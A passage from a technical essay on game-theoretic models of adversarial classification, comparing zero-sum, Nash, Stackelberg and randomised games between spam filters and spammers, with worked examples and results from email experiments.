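A shift of 1 causes no loss and costs the adversary 0.25, yet it doubles F because the data miner must double the weight to keep both margins at 1. The shift that maximises F is 4/3. An adversary that cared only about the loss and its own cost would choose 1.6 and earn almost twice as much.

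If the data miner uses w = 4/3 and b = 1/3, neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the two players' choices form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. When a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, the max-min problem finds the adversary's part of it. The objective F therefore suits players who move without seeing each other, even though the max-min problem looks like one for a leader and a follower. Modelling an adversary who leads would require leaving the data miner's penalty out of the adversary's payoff, and the players would then no longer share one objective. Games in which the players have separate objectives, or in which the data miner leads, need other methods.

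### The adversary's problem can have several peaks

Step 2 of the algorithm is to find the best shift against a fixed classifier. An optimiser can reliably find it if F is concave in α, because every local maximum is then a global one. But the loss is convex in α, as it is in w, because the margin is linear in each. This convexity makes the data miner's minimisation easier but the adversary's maximisation harder. Only the adversary's quadratic cost counteracts it, and that may not be enough to make F concave.

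With hinge loss, the adversary's payoff is never concave in the data it modifies, unless w is zero. As a positive example moves in the direction opposite to w, the slope of its loss jumps from 0 to ‖w‖ when the margin falls to 1. A quadratic cost cannot offset this jump, however large μ is, because its slope changes only gradually.

The logistic loss has no kink, and its second derivative with respect to the margin is at most 1/4, so the average loss curves upwards along w by at most ‖w‖²/4. The adversary's cost curves F downwards by μ. F is therefore concave in α whenever ‖w‖ ≤ 2√μ, which becomes ‖w‖ ≤ 2 with Liu and Chawla's constants. The band between scores of -1 and 1 is 2/‖w‖ wide, so with those constants the condition holds when the band is at least 1 unit wide. A strong penalty on w tends to keep the band that wide, but the condition may fail under a weak penalty, especially if the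 classes are well separated yet close together in the units of the features.

In the two-point game, a classifier with w = 2 and b = 1/2 gives the positive example a score of 2.5. A shift shorter than 0.75 causes no loss but still has a cost, so it lowers the adversary's payoff, and an optimiser that starts from no shift and moves uphill will stay there. Yet a shift of 2 causes a loss of 1.25, which exceeds its cost of 1. A data miner who relied on such an optimiser would wrongly conclude that the classifier was safe.

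### Taking turns may never settle

Several peaks can also keep the players from reaching the equilibrium by taking turns. Starting from the original two points, training gives w = 1 and b = 0. The adversary's best reply is a shift of 1, and retraining then gives w = 2 and b = 1. Against this classifier, the adversary's best shifts are 0 and 2, and both give it a payoff of zero. If it returns to 0, the game is back at the start. If it chooses 2, the two points coincide and the data miner can do no better than w = 0. The adversary then has no reason to shift, so the game again returns to the start. Taking turns therefore never reaches the equilibrium at 4/3. A rule that stops when the adversary's payoff no longer rises would halt after the first round with a shift of 1, because the payoff then falls from 0.25 to zero.

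*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can happen in a much larger class of games. These games are also zero-sum, and the payoff is again the expected hinge loss plus the penalty on w. Unlike Liu and Chawla's adversary, this one incurs no cost and can move every feature of every input by up to ε. Feature j has mean μⱼ for positive inputs and -μⱼ for negative ones, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if |μⱼ| ≤ ε, which lets the adversary push the average positive input across to the negative side.

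Non-robust features make the data miner revise the classifier every round. Suppose that a non-robust feature has a positive weight. The adversary lowers the feature by ε in positive inputs and raises it by ε in negative ones, so that on average it now indicates the wrong class. Retraining on these data gives the feature a zero or negative weight, and if the weight is negative, the adversary reverses the direction of its changes. When there are many such features and the penalty is strong enough, their combined weight does not shrink to zero, and the classifier never converges.

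The same game does have an equilibrium, in which all non-robust features have zero weight. There, the adversary moves each non-robust feature only far enough to bring both class means to zero, so the data miner cannot exploit the feature in either direction. If the adversary used its full power, it would change what the feature indicates about the class and give the data miner a usable signal.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones that the adversary could reverse. Alternating training produced a classifier that labelled every unaltered test input correctly, but none correctly when the adversary could alter them. They compared it with a method that writes the adversary's best reply into the data miner's objective as a formula, so that the data miner anticipates the attack instead of responding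 to the previous one. This classifier was right 70% of the time with or without an attack, the most that the one dependable feature allows. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the anticipating classifier reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth step, and the alternating one about 20%.

In practice, people seldom retrain fully between attacks, and this helps. When the data miner took only one small step towards its best reply per round, the two methods performed about equally well on the digits. One more step per round lowered the accuracy of alternating training under attack by 10 percentage points, and two more lowered it by almost 20. Liu and Chawla's algorithm retrains fully each time, as the theorem assumes. But its adversary is penalised for distance, which discourages the long moves that reverse a feature's meaning, and the algorithm can settle, as it did in 8 rounds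 on Gaussian data. Whether it settles depends on the data and on both penalties.

### Moving one class or both

The outcome also depends on which inputs the adversary moves. If the adversary added the same α to every input, positive and negative, each score w·x + b would change by w·α. The data miner could restore the original scores by subtracting w·α from the intercept, which would leave w unchanged and so not increase the penalty. An adversary who leads would then gain nothing from any shift and could avoid its cost by leaving the inputs unchanged.

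An adversary who takes the classifier as fixed does hardly better. The intercept b is not penalised, so at the data miner's best reply the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero, and the slopes aᵢ of the two classes balance. A small shift common to both classes then raises the loss on one as much as it lowers the loss on the other. The adversary could gain only from a large shift, and retraining would undo that gain.

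Moving the positive class alone breaks this balance because it changes the distance between the classes, which no choice of intercept can offset. Liu and Chawla's figures show only the positive class moving, and their results depend on it. The assumption is sensible for spam, since people who send legitimate mail have no reason to imitate spammers. It would be less sensible if honest senders also adapted to the filter, as a newsletter's publisher might after finding its messages blocked. The cancellation also requires an unpenalised intercept; without one, even the same shift in both classes would do some harm.

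### Does either player care about the loss?

All these calculations assume that the loss measures what the players want, which is doubtful for the adversary. A real spammer has no reason to alter messages that already get through, but Liu and Chawla's adversary will still move them. In the two-point game with w = 1 and b = -3, the positive example is already misclassified with a score of -2. The adversary still pushes it one unit further, because the move raises the average hinge loss by 0.5 and subtracts only 0.25 from its payoff.

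Robey, Pappas and colleagues make a related complaint in their research on neural networks, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). They argue that an adversary that maximises a surrogate may fail to cause an error even when it could, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. Suppose there are ten classes, and one attack leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11, another class with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the logistic loss is 2.2. A second attack gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, which causes an error but a loss of only 0.7. An adversary that maximises the loss will therefore choose the first attack. Robey and colleagues conclude that the data miner should go on minimising a surrogate while the adversary maximises the amount by which some wrong class outscores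 the right one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and adds that training against such weak attacks need not make a classifier more robust.

The objection no longer applies when there are two classes and each input has its own limit. Hinge and logistic loss never rise as the margin rises, so the attack that lowers the margin as far as possible also maximises the loss, and it causes an error if any permitted attack can. In Liu and Chawla's game, the direction of the shift is also right, since moving against w is the quickest way to lower every positive margin. But the loss distorts the distance, because the adversary weighs the penalty for a larger shift against damage that may include no new errors.

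For the data miner, the trouble is that a loss treats the two kinds of error alike unless someone weights them. A zero-sum payoff compounds this by crediting the adversary with the loss on legitimate mail, though a spammer earns nothing when a filter blocks somebody's invoice. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, start instead from the costs of detection and false alarms. With probability p the data miner faces an adversary, and otherwise an ordinary user whose behaviour follows a known distribution. An attack v brings the adversary a reward R(v), and detection costs it c_d. The payoffs are

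- adversary: R(v) - c_d if the classifier flags v, and R(v) if it does not;
- data miner: minus the adversary's payoff, minus ((1 - p)/p) × c_fa × (the share of ordinary users flagged).

Here c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and (1 - p)/p is the ratio of ordinary users to adversaries. The data miner may use any rule for flagging, linear or not, and may choose among rules at random.

Suppose half the apps in an app store are malicious. A malicious app can show a few deceptive advertisements (mild) for a reward of 1, or many (heavy) for a reward of 2, and its owner loses 2 if the store removes it. Of the honest apps, 90% look like mild advertisers and 10% like heavy ones, and the store loses 1 for each honest app it removes. No fixed rule is stable. If the store removes only heavy advertisers, malicious apps switch to mild advertising, and the store then gains by removing mild advertisers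 too. If it removes both, heavy advertising earns malicious apps more, so the only mild advertisers left to remove are honest apps. At equilibrium, the store removes every heavy advertiser and each mild one with probability 1/2, while 45% of malicious apps are mild and 55% are heavy. Both kinds of attack then earn zero on average.

The general solution has the same form. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the data miner can do equally well using only threshold rules, which flag an input if its reward to the adversary reaches a threshold that the data miner draws at random. With N possible attacks, this reduces the number of rules to consider from 2^N to N + 1. Where detection is uncertain, the adversary chooses each attack in proportion to how often ordinary users produce the same features.

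Their game is not zero-sum, because false alarms reduce only the data miner's payoff. But the false-alarm term depends only on the classifier, so the adversary's choice of attack cannot alter it. Adding it to the adversary's payoff therefore leaves the best replies unchanged, as with the penalty on w, so the equilibria are those of a zero-sum game and linear programming can find them. The same reasoning applies to part of Liu and Chawla's payoff. When the adversary moves only spam, the loss on legitimate mail depends only on w and b. Crediting the adversary with that loss leaves the equilibria unchanged if the players move simultaneously, but not if the adversary moves first, because the adversary will then favour attacks that provoke false alarms.

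Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the best boundary follows the adversary's reward. Any classifier whose boundary has a fixed shape, including linear ones such as logistic regression, will therefore be suboptimal however well the data miner trains it, unless the reward has that shape. Their model assumes that the data miner knows the reward of every attack, but an email provider rarely knows what each spam message would earn.

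The model also excludes spam filtering, the application for which Liu and Chawla built theirs. It assumes that the adversary is rewarded even if the classifier detects the attack, as when a malicious app makes money before it is removed. But the authors point out that a spam message sent straight to the junk folder earns nothing. They also assume that the penalty for detection is the same for every attack, which would not suit tax fraud, where the fine depends on the amount concealed.

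Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, assume that the data miner knows only the probability of each objective the adversary might have, not the actual objective. The equilibrium classifiers are again threshold rules, and they have few enough parameters that the data miner can find a nearly optimal classifier by training.

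## When does the game have a single equilibrium?

In Liu and Chawla's game, the adversary's payoff is the data miner's loss, so the adversary keeps altering messages that already get through. Brückner and colleagues give each player its own cost function and work out when the resulting game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness depends on the penalties, and the data miner has to penalise its weights more strongly when the adversary can change the data more freely.

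### A separate cost for each player

Let xᵢ be an original input and x′ᵢ its altered version. The data miner's cost is

J = Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w·x′ᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

and the adversary's cost is

K = Σᵢ vᵢ k(w·x′ᵢ) + (μ/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ - xᵢ‖².

The positive weights uᵢ and vᵢ express how much each player cares about message i, and each player's weights add up to 1. The second term of K penalises changes to the messages, and a larger μ makes the penalty heavier. The score has no intercept here. With equal weights of 1/n, J averages the losses instead of summing them, so a given λ has the same effect as nλ in a summed objective.

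In Nash logistic regression, ℓ is the logistic loss and k(s) = ln(1 + exp(s)), so the adversary's loss increases with the score whatever the label. This reflects the fact that any sender is worse off when the filter blocks a message. For spam this conflicts with the data miner's loss, but for legitimate mail the two losses are identical.

This choice removes two difficulties of the zero-sum game. First, k flattens out as the score becomes more negative, so the adversary has almost no reason to alter a message that already passes. Second, k is convex, so for every w, K has a single minimum. This minimum is the adversary's only best reply, and a descent method will find it.

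### Why several equilibria are a problem

If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, each player can choose a strategy from any of them and the payoffs will be the same. This is no longer true when the players' interests partly coincide.

Suppose the only message is a legitimate newsletter with one feature, x, which starts at 0. The provider and the publisher both want it delivered, so both want the score wx to be low. They can achieve this with a negative weight w and a positive feature x, or the other way round. With λ = μ = 1/4, the game has three equilibria, listed in the first three rows of the table.

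| Weight w | Feature x | Each player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| -1.05 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 1.05 | -1.05 | 0.43 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.52 |

In the last row, the players follow different equilibria. The provider expects the publisher to lower the feature, while the publisher expects the provider to reward a higher value, so the filter blocks the newsletter. As both strengths shrink towards zero, the loss from such a mismatch grows without limit, while the loss when they follow the same equilibrium falls to zero.

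Brückner and colleagues recommend playing a Nash equilibrium only when it is unique. They also assume that the players move simultaneously, minimise their own costs and know each other's cost functions, although an email provider can only guess at a spammer's cost function.

### Conditions on the losses and penalties

The game has at least one equilibrium if three conditions hold. Both losses must be convex and twice continuously differentiable, meaning their curvature changes without jumps. Both penalties must be strongly convex and also twice continuously differentiable. Each player must choose from a set that is closed, bounded and convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members.

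The squared norm and the squared distance meet the conditions on penalties. Word features do not meet the condition on choices, because a message either contains a word or does not. Brückner and colleagues let the adversary use fractional values, which gives it options that no spammer has. They expect the resulting classifier to be more cautious than it should be, but less cautious than one built for the worst case.

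A unique equilibrium also requires the two losses to have the same curvature at every score and the product λμ to be large enough. A further technical condition is needed, which holds whenever the penalty for altering one message does not depend on changes to the others.

The proof uses a theorem that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. The theorem puts the slope of J with respect to w and the slope of K with respect to each altered input into one list. If the change in these slopes multiplied by the change in the choices is positive between any two different pairs of choices, the game cannot have two equilibria. If two equilibria both lay inside the permitted sets, every slope would be zero at each of them, so the product would be zero rather than positive. A similar argument covers equilibria on the boundary.

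The case of one message and one feature contains the main idea. Let ℓ′ and k′ be the slopes of the two losses with respect to the score, and h their common curvature. For a small change s in w and t in x, the product is

h(xs + wt)² + λs² + (ℓ′ + k′)st + μt².

The first term is never negative because the losses are convex and their equal curvatures make it a perfect square. With unequal curvatures it could be negative. The other terms are the two penalties and a cross term, which arises because each player's choice changes the other's slope. Together they are positive whenever 4λμ > (ℓ′ + k′)². Under logistic loss, |ℓ′ + k′| is always less than 2, so λμ ≥ 1 is enough. The general proof splits a large matrix into parts in the same way and can weight the adversary's slopes to allow for differences between uᵢ and vᵢ.

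A zero-sum game fails this test for a different reason. The cross term vanishes because the slopes cancel, but the adversary's cost is the negative of a convex loss, so the curvatures can be equal only if the loss is a straight line.

Brückner and Scheffer published the first version of the theorem in 2009, but its proof was flawed. The mathematician Christian Kanzow found the error and became a co-author of the 2012 paper. The original proof wrote the matrix as a sum of two matrices and showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, but the eigenvalues of the sum need not. For instance, the matrices with rows (1, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (4, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, yet their sum has eigenvalues 6 and -2.

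### The rule for the two strengths

For Nash logistic regression, the condition on the penalties is

λμ ≥ n Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ.

With equal weights the right-hand side is 1, so the rule becomes

λ ≥ 1/μ.

If μ = 8, the data miner needs λ of at least 0.125, or 50 if the objective sums the loss over 400 messages instead of averaging it. If the adversary is penalised only a quarter as much for the same change, so that μ = 2, λ must be four times as large, at least 0.5. The units of the features do not matter, because measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres changes λ and μ by reciprocal factors and leaves their product the same.

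The penalties needed also depend on how each player weights the messages. If both players put almost all their weight on the same tenth of the messages, λμ must be at least about 10. If they put it on different messages, the sum of uᵢvᵢ is small and weaker penalties suffice.

Brückner and colleagues see the rule as confirming the intuition that a weakly regularised model will perform poorly when the training data are a poor guide to future data. But the theorem is only about uniqueness, so a classifier can satisfy the rule and still filter badly if the penalty leaves it too little freedom to separate the classes.

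The rule is also sufficient but not necessary. In the newsletter game, zero is the only equilibrium unless λμ is below 1/4, a quarter of what the rule requires. The rule is so strict because of legitimate mail. For spam, ℓ′ + k′ lies between -1 and 1. For legitimate mail, it lies between 0 and 2, approaching 2 only when the filter gives the message a very high score. As long as legitimate mail has negative scores, the sum stays below 1 in absolute value for both classes, and λμ = 1/4 would be enough to outweigh it.

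An unpenalised intercept can invalidate the guarantee, because the penalty is then not strongly convex in all the quantities the data miner chooses. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that the SVM itself can have several solutions in this case. They suggest either leaving out the intercept, as Brückner and colleagues do, or adding a small penalty on its square.

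### A smooth replacement for hinge loss

The hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink, so the theorem does not apply to it. Brückner and colleagues wanted to keep the SVM's reliance on support vectors alone, and designed the trigonometric loss for this purpose. For a margin m and a fixed smoothness s > 0, it is

- -m if m < -s,
- (s - m)/2 - (s/π) cos(πm/2s) if m is between -s and s,
- 0 if m > s.

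The two outer pieces are straight lines, like those of the hinge loss. Between them the slope rises smoothly from -1 to 0, and the curvature is (π/4s) cos(πm/2s), which is zero at both joins. The Nash SVM uses this loss for the data miner, and the adversary's loss is the same with the label set to -1. The condition for a single equilibrium is the same as for logistic regression, except that with equal weights λμ must be strictly greater than 1.

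The trigonometric loss is smaller than the hinge loss near the boundary. With s = 1, a margin of zero incurs a loss of 0.18, compared with 1 under hinge loss, so the total is no longer an upper bound on the number of errors. The loss is still calibrated on unaltered data, because it is convex with slope -1/2 at zero. But because it is curved there, it has only a square-root bound on excess error, whereas the hinge loss has a linear one. A very small s would also be a problem, because the loss would approach max(0, -m) and the data miner could reduce its regularised loss to almost zero by setting w = 0.

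### How the Nash classifiers performed on email

Brückner and colleagues tested both classifiers on four email collections, each in chronological order. The largest held 169,612 messages from an email provider, dated 2007 to 2010. The others were 128,117 messages from mailing lists and a spam trap, 108,178 from the authors' own mail, and 75,496 from the public TREC 2007 collection.

Two methods compute the equilibrium. The first finds both players' best replies and moves part of the way towards them, choosing a step that brings the pair closer to equilibrium. The second, extragradient descent, takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to take the actual step. Both methods avoid full jumps to the best replies, because players who take turns making such jumps may never settle.

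The first experiment checked the uniqueness rule by running the methods from random starting points on samples of 400 messages. All runs reached the same equilibrium, to within numerical precision, when λμ was 1 or 2 and also when it was too small by a factor of 2 or 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria. The paper's text gives these violations as factors of 8 and 16, while the legend of its graph gives 16 and 64. The results suggest that the rule is conservative. The factor of 4 matches the newsletter game, though with real email this may be a coincidence.

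The second experiment compared the filters with and without an attack. The data miner trained on one sample of 400 messages, and the adversary made its equilibrium changes to another. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags).

| Collection | Logistic regression, no attack | Logistic regression, attack | Nash version, no attack | Nash version, attack |
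|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Authors' mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the attack hardly affected the Nash version, but that version scored lower when nobody attacked. If the F-measures are weighted by how often attacks occur, the Nash version scores higher overall only if the adversary attacks more than about 72% of the time on the provider's mail, or about 14% on the mailing lists. The test favours the Nash version because the adversary used exactly the strategy that the model predicts.

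A third experiment used real spam. The researchers trained each filter on old messages and tested it on 20 successive later batches from each collection, giving 80 comparisons per pair of filters. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and worse in 5. The Nash SVM beat the ordinary SVM in 65 and lost in 2. It also beat an SVM designed to withstand the deletion of features in 57 and lost in 3. The test has the same weaknesses as Liu and Chawla's email experiment, but the Nash filters' advantage was consistent. It was smallest on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months.

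The gain must come from training on data that the modelled adversary has altered, not from the trigonometric loss. An SVM that used this loss without the game performed worse than the ordinary SVM in 53 comparisons and better in none.

The modelled adversary also behaved plausibly. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression predicted an average of 22.5 added and 31.2 deleted words per spam message, but only 0.7 and 1.0 per legitimate message. The model allows changes to legitimate mail, but most of it already has a low score, where k is almost flat, so the adversary would gain little by altering it.

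Finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training, and the benefit shrank as the number of training messages grew. A more serious problem was that the adversary's strength μ could not be estimated. The researchers had hoped to choose both λ and μ by testing on messages slightly newer than the training data. This worked for λ once μ was fixed, but changing μ barely affected the F-measure on those messages, although it did matter on later ones. They settled on μ = 8 for logistic regression and μ = 2 for the SVM. A provider can therefore easily apply the rule λ ≥ 1/μ to an assumed adversary, but cannot easily check whether real spammers have that μ.

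### When the data miner moves first

Uniqueness matters less if one player sees the other's choice before moving, because that player doesn't have to guess. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) study a game in which the data miner publishes w and the adversary responds. They reject the opposite order, in which the adversary moves first, as contrary to the intuition of an adversarial problem. If the adversary has several equally good replies, the data miner prepares for the one that is worst for the data miner.

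Such nested problems are hard in general, but the squared distance in K simplifies this one. If the features can take any real values and k is convex with a continuous slope, the adversary has one best reply, which is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ - (nvᵢ/μ) k′(w·x′ᵢ) w.

As in Liu and Chawla's game, the attack shifts messages in the direction opposite to the weight vector, so a single number describes the change to each message. The data miner can add the formula for this attack to its own optimisation problem as a constraint, which combines the two nested problems into one.

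With equal weights, the attack lowers a score by k′‖w‖²/μ. If μ = 2, ‖w‖ = 1 and a spam message has a score of 1, the attack lowers the score to about 0.67 under the logistic version of k. Doubling the weights raises the original score to 2, but the attack still lowers it to about 0.67. A data miner who treated the altered message as fixed would expect the larger weights to double its score, while one who leads can see that the score after the attack will stay about the same.

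A strictly convex cost of change guarantees that the adversary has a single reply. The game does not need λμ to exceed any threshold, or the two losses to have equal curvature. Solving the problem with standard software also requires the data miner's loss to be twice continuously differentiable and the adversary's three times, which again excludes the hinge loss for that method. The combined problem is generally not convex, so the software may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

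Brückner and Scheffer compare three adversaries:

- The worst-case adversary has the negative of the data miner's loss as its own loss. This violates the convexity condition and needs a separate method.
- The linear adversary has k(s) = s, so it values every reduction in score equally.
- The logistic adversary has the same k as in Nash logistic regression.

The linear case has a simple solution even with hinge loss. Every score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/μ, so the data miner trains an SVM that requires a margin of 1 + κ for spam and 1 - κ for legitimate mail. An unpenalised intercept would cancel this drop, as it does when Liu and Chawla's adversary moves both classes together. The game would then change only the intercept, making the filter more likely to flag mail.

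On the same four email collections, with logistic loss for the data miner throughout, the logistic version beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. Against Nash logistic regression it won 16 and lost 14, so the order of moves made little difference. The adversary's goal mattered far more. The worst-case version beat ordinary logistic regression 29 to 0, but it won only 2 comparisons against Nash logistic regression and lost 57. This supports the argument that a spammer's goal is not the exact opposite of an email provider's.

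### Randomised choices

Rota Bulò and colleagues keep the simultaneous moves but let both players randomise. The data miner draws its weights from a normal distribution, and the adversary draws each altered input from another. Each player chooses the means and standard deviations of its own distributions to minimise its expected cost.

Randomising makes the hinge loss usable because averaging removes its kink, so the expected loss changes smoothly with the average margin. At a margin of exactly 1 the hinge loss is zero, but if the margin varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.2. The expected loss has no exact formula, so the researchers treat each score as normally distributed, which is reasonable when there are many features.

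An equilibrium exists if the expected costs are continuous and each is convex in its own player's choices. Guaranteeing uniqueness also requires strongly convex penalties and, again, a large enough product of the two players' penalty strengths, although the curvature of the expected losses now counts towards that product. The researchers nevertheless leave the SVM's intercept unpenalised, which gives up the guarantee.

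They argue that enforcing a unique equilibrium can be counterproductive. The data miner can satisfy the condition by raising λ, but this may leave the classifier too rigid to fit closely around the legitimate class. It can also assume a larger μ, which means training against a weaker adversary. In both cases the boundary may stay loose, so spam can pass without closely imitating legitimate mail. The argument rests on a two-dimensional illustration, but the conflict is real, because the penalties that make the equilibrium unique also limit what the data miner can learn from the game.

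Their experiments used a harsher opponent than the game assumes. This opponent knew the classifier exactly and made the most damaging changes it could to each malicious test input, within a fixed limit. The researchers measured the share of attacks detected when the filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate inputs. On images of handwritten digits, the Nash SVM resisted attack better than an ordinary SVM. But on the TREC 2007 spam, only the randomised classifier and the feature-deletion SVM did better than the ordinary SVM. The results were similar for malicious PDF files, where those two classifiers detected slightly less when there was no attack.

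The Nash SVM did well against later spam in the earlier study, but it gave little protection on the same kind of data once an attacker could see its weights and exploit the largest. This is a reason for caution about relying on equilibrium play. The researchers chose each method's regularisation strengths for the best average detection under attack, without requiring a unique equilibrium, so the comparison does not test the uniqueness rule.

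Randomness can make a surrogate loss unnecessary. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) assumes that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution. The adversary transforms the positive inputs, subject to a limit on the average squared change. The data miner maximises the share of positive inputs it detects, subject to a limit on false alarms. Because the data are normal, these shares vary smoothly with the weights, and each player's best reply is the solution of a convex problem. The game needs no penalty on w, only a bound that fixes its scale. However, this result depends on the inputs being normally distributed, and word counts in email are far from normal.

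### Adversaries with several best replies

The Stackelberg game of 2011 has a manageable solution because the adversary always has a single best reply. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops that requirement. "Bilevel" means that the adversary's problem is nested inside the data miner's, and "pessimistic" means that the data miner expects the most harmful of the adversary's best replies.

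Their adversary writes new messages instead of altering old ones. It chooses how often each word should appear, and a smooth function turns random numbers into values close to 0 or 1. The data miner trains on both the original and generated messages. Nothing penalises the adversary for moving away from the original data, so the data miner limits the adversary's influence by deciding how many messages it may generate.

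Both losses need to be twice continuously differentiable, but the adversary's cost can have several minima. The experiments use logistic loss with a squared-norm penalty for the data miner, and logistic loss with the labels reversed for the adversary. The method does not require a particular penalty strength.

The researchers prove that the adversary can have several best replies by giving two different settings that are equally good for it. But both settings generate the same message, so they harm the data miner equally. Pessimism matters only when equally good replies generate different messages.

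Without convexity, the solution also comes with weaker guarantees. The method looks for a point where the relevant slopes are zero. Under certain regularity conditions, they must be zero at a solution, but they can also be zero at points that are not best replies. With 1,000 words, there are 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. The algorithm solved them to the required precision in every run whose convergence the researchers plotted, but the quality of the classifier depended heavily on the starting values of the adversary's word frequencies.

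How the researchers set up the adversary may contribute to this. They start with a very steep function, so that generated values are nearly always 0 or 1. If a random number lies only 0.01 from the step, the slope is about 0.000004, so changing the word's frequency slightly has almost no effect on the generated value. Many of the adversary's equations are then nearly satisfied from the outset, and the algorithm has little to correct. The researchers got the most consistent results by starting from word frequencies found in real training messages.

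They used two collections, one of 68,338 emails and the other of about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews. In each, they trained on the oldest 2,000 items and tested on later years. On the emails, their model was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001. From 2003 on, it beat the 2011 Stackelberg model every year for at least one setting of the amount of generated data. On the reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, but their model beat it at every setting from 2012 to 2014.

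The last result is the most convincing, because it does not depend on picking a good setting after seeing the results. Small amounts of generated data, equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, generally worked best, and large amounts often made the classifier worse. As with μ in the Nash game, the data miner has to decide how powerful an adversary to assume before seeing future messages.

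## When is regularisation the same as protection against an adversary?

Xu and colleagues showed that the SVM's penalty on w can act as protection against an adversary. Suppose the data miner's payoff has no penalty, but the data miner expects an adversary to move the training inputs by a total distance of at most c across all inputs. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, the best defence is the classifier given by an SVM with a norm penalty of strength c. Bertsimas and Fertis found the same result independently in 2008.

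### The worst attack under a shared budget

Fix any w and b, and write mᵢ for the margin of example i and ‖w‖∗ for the dual norm of w. The theorem states that

worst total hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 - mᵢ) + c‖w‖∗.

The proof first shows that the damage cannot exceed c‖w‖∗. Moving input i by a distance tᵢ lowers its margin by at most tᵢ‖w‖∗. The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of margin lost, so the loss on example i rises by at most tᵢ‖w‖∗. The distances sum to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗.

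The second step shows that the adversary can do this much damage. Since no linear classifier separates the data, at least one example has a margin of zero or less. For that example, each unit of margin lost adds one unit of hinge loss. The adversary uses its whole budget to push this example in the direction that lowers its margin fastest, which reduces the margin by c‖w‖∗ and raises the loss by the same amount. The equation therefore holds for every w and b, so the same classifier minimises both sides.

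Only the second step uses non-separability, and any example with a margin of at most 1 would also work there. If every margin were above 1, the adversary would have to use up part of its budget before the loss began to rise, so the formula would overstate the damage. This can happen only on separable data, where the penalised loss is an upper bound on the worst loss.

In the three-point example with w = 1 and b = 0, the margins are 2, -1.5 and 1, and the total hinge loss is 2.5. With a budget of 0.4, the adversary can move the misclassified point from -1.5 to -1.9, which raises the total to 2.9. Moving the negative point from -1 to -0.6 raises it by the same amount. Moving the positive point from 2 to 1.6 would not raise the loss, because its margin would still be above 1.

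The result does not depend on how freely the adversary can divide its budget. Xu and colleagues prove it for a range of adversaries, from one who may move only a single input by up to c to one who may split c among the inputs in any proportions. This works because every adversary in the range can carry out the attack on one example, and none can do better. If the data miner's payoff already includes another penalty, c‖w‖∗ is added to it.

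However, this attack is as strange a model of spam as Liu and Chawla's, whose adversary also alters messages that already get through. In the example, an adversary with a budget of 0.4 could not cause any new errors, because the nearest correctly classified point is a distance of 1 from the boundary. The norm penalty is equivalent to protection against a rise in hinge loss, not against new errors.

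### From the norm to the squared norm

The theorem produces a penalty of c‖w‖∗, while the usual SVM has (λ/2)‖w‖² with the l2 norm. For an adversary whose budget is also measured in the l2 norm, Xu and colleagues note that the two problems are equivalent up to a change in the strength of the penalty. The condition for the minimum gives the conversion. The weights of the usual SVM satisfy λw = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ is the size of the loss's slope at example i. With the penalty c‖w‖, the left-hand side becomes cw/‖w‖. Both conditions hold for the same w if

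c = λ‖w‖.

If λ = 2 and training produces weights of length 0.2, the classifier is also the best defence against a shared budget of 0.4. The data miner can't calculate this budget from λ alone, because it also depends on the trained weights. Raising λ shortens the weights, but never by enough to reduce the budget. However, a norm penalty of finite strength can force all the weights to be exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty only shrinks them towards zero, unless zero weights already minimise the loss.

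The conversion also shows how weak this adversary can be. Suppose a filter trained on 5,000 messages has λ = 1 and weights of length 5. The budget is then 5 for the whole collection, or an average of 0.001 per message. If each feature counts a word, the adversary could add one word to each of five messages, whereas real spammers alter every message they send.

### Choosing the norm and the budget

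The penalty depends on which norm limits the adversary's changes. If the budget c limits the l-infinity norm of each change, the penalty is c times the l1 norm of w, which is also common in practice. For the weights (3, -4) and a budget of 0.4, the penalty is 2.0 against an l2 adversary and 2.8 against an l-infinity one.

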